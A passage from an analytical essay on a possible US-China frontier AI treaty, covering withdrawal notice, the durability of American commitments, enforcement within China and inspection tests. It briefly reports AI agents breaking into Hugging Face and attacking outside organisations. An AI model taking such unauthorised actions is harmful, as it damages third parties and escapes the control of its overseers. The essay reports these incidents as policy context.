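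A short notice period also gives the other members less time to prepare. If a country announced its withdrawal after secretly collecting chips, four months might not be enough for the others to catch up. Finke would drop the clause if every country capable of frontier AI had signed.

### Would an American promise last?

The United States has left several major agreements after a change of president, which is a problem for any treaty meant to last for years. It left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Paris climate agreement twice, and it abandoned the Iran nuclear deal while Iran was still complying. The Senate had approved the missile treaty, so ratification doesn't guarantee that the United States will stay.

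Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why a promise about AI would be especially hard to believe, using the example of an American promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. Leaders and their aims change, so China can't assume that the next president will share the intentions of the one who made the promise. The gains from breaking it would also grow as AI became more powerful. A president might sincerely promise restraint in 2029 and find in 2031 that breaking the promise offered far more than expected.

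A cap on training would reduce this second problem by keeping the United States from building the systems that would make the promise tempting to break. It would do less about changes of president, because a new president could give four months' notice and restart training.

Public opinion gives some reason to expect that the United States would keep an AI treaty. In an AP-NORC poll in early October 2026, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said it was developing too slowly (josefely 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*). Four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep safety rules even if they slow development (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). A president who left an AI treaty would therefore face opposition from voters in both parties.

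But voters who support safety rules may not support a promise to China. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, particularly if breaking it seemed to benefit the country. A president could say that China had cheated and withhold the evidence as secret. Many of the voters who now want slower development might then want the United States to race ahead.

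Congress could make a treaty more durable by writing its limits into American law. A president who wanted to abandon them would then have to persuade Congress to repeal them or openly refuse to enforce them. The Democrats will hold 56 of 100 Senate seats in the new Congress, by Wiblin's count, and some Republican senators also want rules on AI. Approving a treaty takes two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all of them vote. Overriding a presidential veto takes the same share in both chambers. However, only the president can negotiate a treaty, and Trump opposes binding limits. He would have to change his mind for the United States to sign a treaty before 2029, and a later treaty would depend on a future president.

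### Enforcement inside China

A Chinese leader who wanted to comply would still have to control companies and local officials. China's national regulators aren't independent of the Communist Party, and they often enforce rules in short campaigns when party leaders demand action. Between campaigns, local governments do much of the enforcement, and their officials win promotion partly by attracting investment.

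Some local governments in northern China under-reported air pollution and interfered with monitoring equipment to protect their factories, until Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed local officials. A city that had attracted a leading AI company might similarly warn it before an inspection or accept a false report of its computing use. Foreign governments would struggle to tell whether Beijing had ordered the breach, as they did with the CFC-11 emissions from eastern China.

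China's political system could also help. If the party's leaders made compliance a priority, they could order an AI company to stop training without waiting for a court or a new law. China already admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency to some civilian nuclear sites. A treaty that offered training and equipment to local inspectors would probably be easier for Beijing to accept than one whose terms showed open distrust of them.

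The American government would also have trouble controlling the country's frontier AI companies, which are private, rich and politically influential, and could challenge inspections in court. The companies have trouble controlling their own systems too. In July 2026, OpenAI found that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. An American company might therefore accidentally break a treaty, and Beijing might not believe that the breach was unintentional.

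### What the two sides really dispute

Sceptics and supporters of a frontier AI treaty both think that AI is a core interest for the United States and China, that neither country would rely on trust alone, and that a treaty without checks would be worth little. They differ mainly on how governments judge the danger, whether a cheater could gain a lasting advantage, and whether inspections can work without exposing secrets.

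McGuire concedes that an accident might change how governments judge the danger. He describes waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis as one way to get an agreement, but thinks relying on that would be irresponsible. So far the evidence favours the sceptics. By November 2026, AI agents had attacked outside organisations, and network outages around the world had raised fears of attacks by AI. The two governments responded with an incident channel and vague talk of guardrails.

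Sceptics would have reason to reconsider if Washington or Beijing stopped a leading company's training run to protect its own people, without a concession from abroad. A government that had given up something valuable for safety at home would be easier to believe when it promised to do so in a treaty. Supporters should lose confidence if both governments responded to a much worse accident by speeding up AI development.

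Nobody knows whether AI could give a cheater a lasting advantage. Patell and Guest note that to gain one, a country would need to prevent its rival from retaliating with nuclear weapons, which would take several difficult technical achievements at once. Finke estimates the American lead over China at around seven months, and McGuire estimates it at eight. If followers keep catching up within a year, a cheater's lead would probably fade, and the other countries could punish the cheater by resuming their own training. If AI systems do most of the research on their successors and the leader pulls steadily ahead, countries become more likely to break the treaty to race ahead, and its supporters would have to rely much more on detecting cheating early.

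The same uncertainty complicates McGuire's plan to widen the American lead. A much weaker China might accept limits out of fear. But Patell and Guest warn that if a rival thought the United States was close to an overwhelming advantage, it might consider attacking first. The United States would also have less reason to accept limits if it were two years ahead.

The dispute over whether inspections would expose secrets is the easiest to settle by experiment. An inspector who can see everything a data centre does could learn how its models work, what the army uses them for and which buildings to bomb. The proposed recordings of network traffic and limits on chip connections, like the missile sensor designed for the INF Treaty, should reveal a breach and little else. But nobody has shown that they would work against a government determined to cheat.

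The United States and China could each open one civilian data centre to the other's inspectors for a year, while a team from the host country tried to hide a training run from them. If the inspectors found the run without learning how the models worked, sceptics could no longer call verification impossible, at least for declared sites. If they missed it, or if either government refused to open even a civilian site, supporters would have much less reason to expect a treaty to work.
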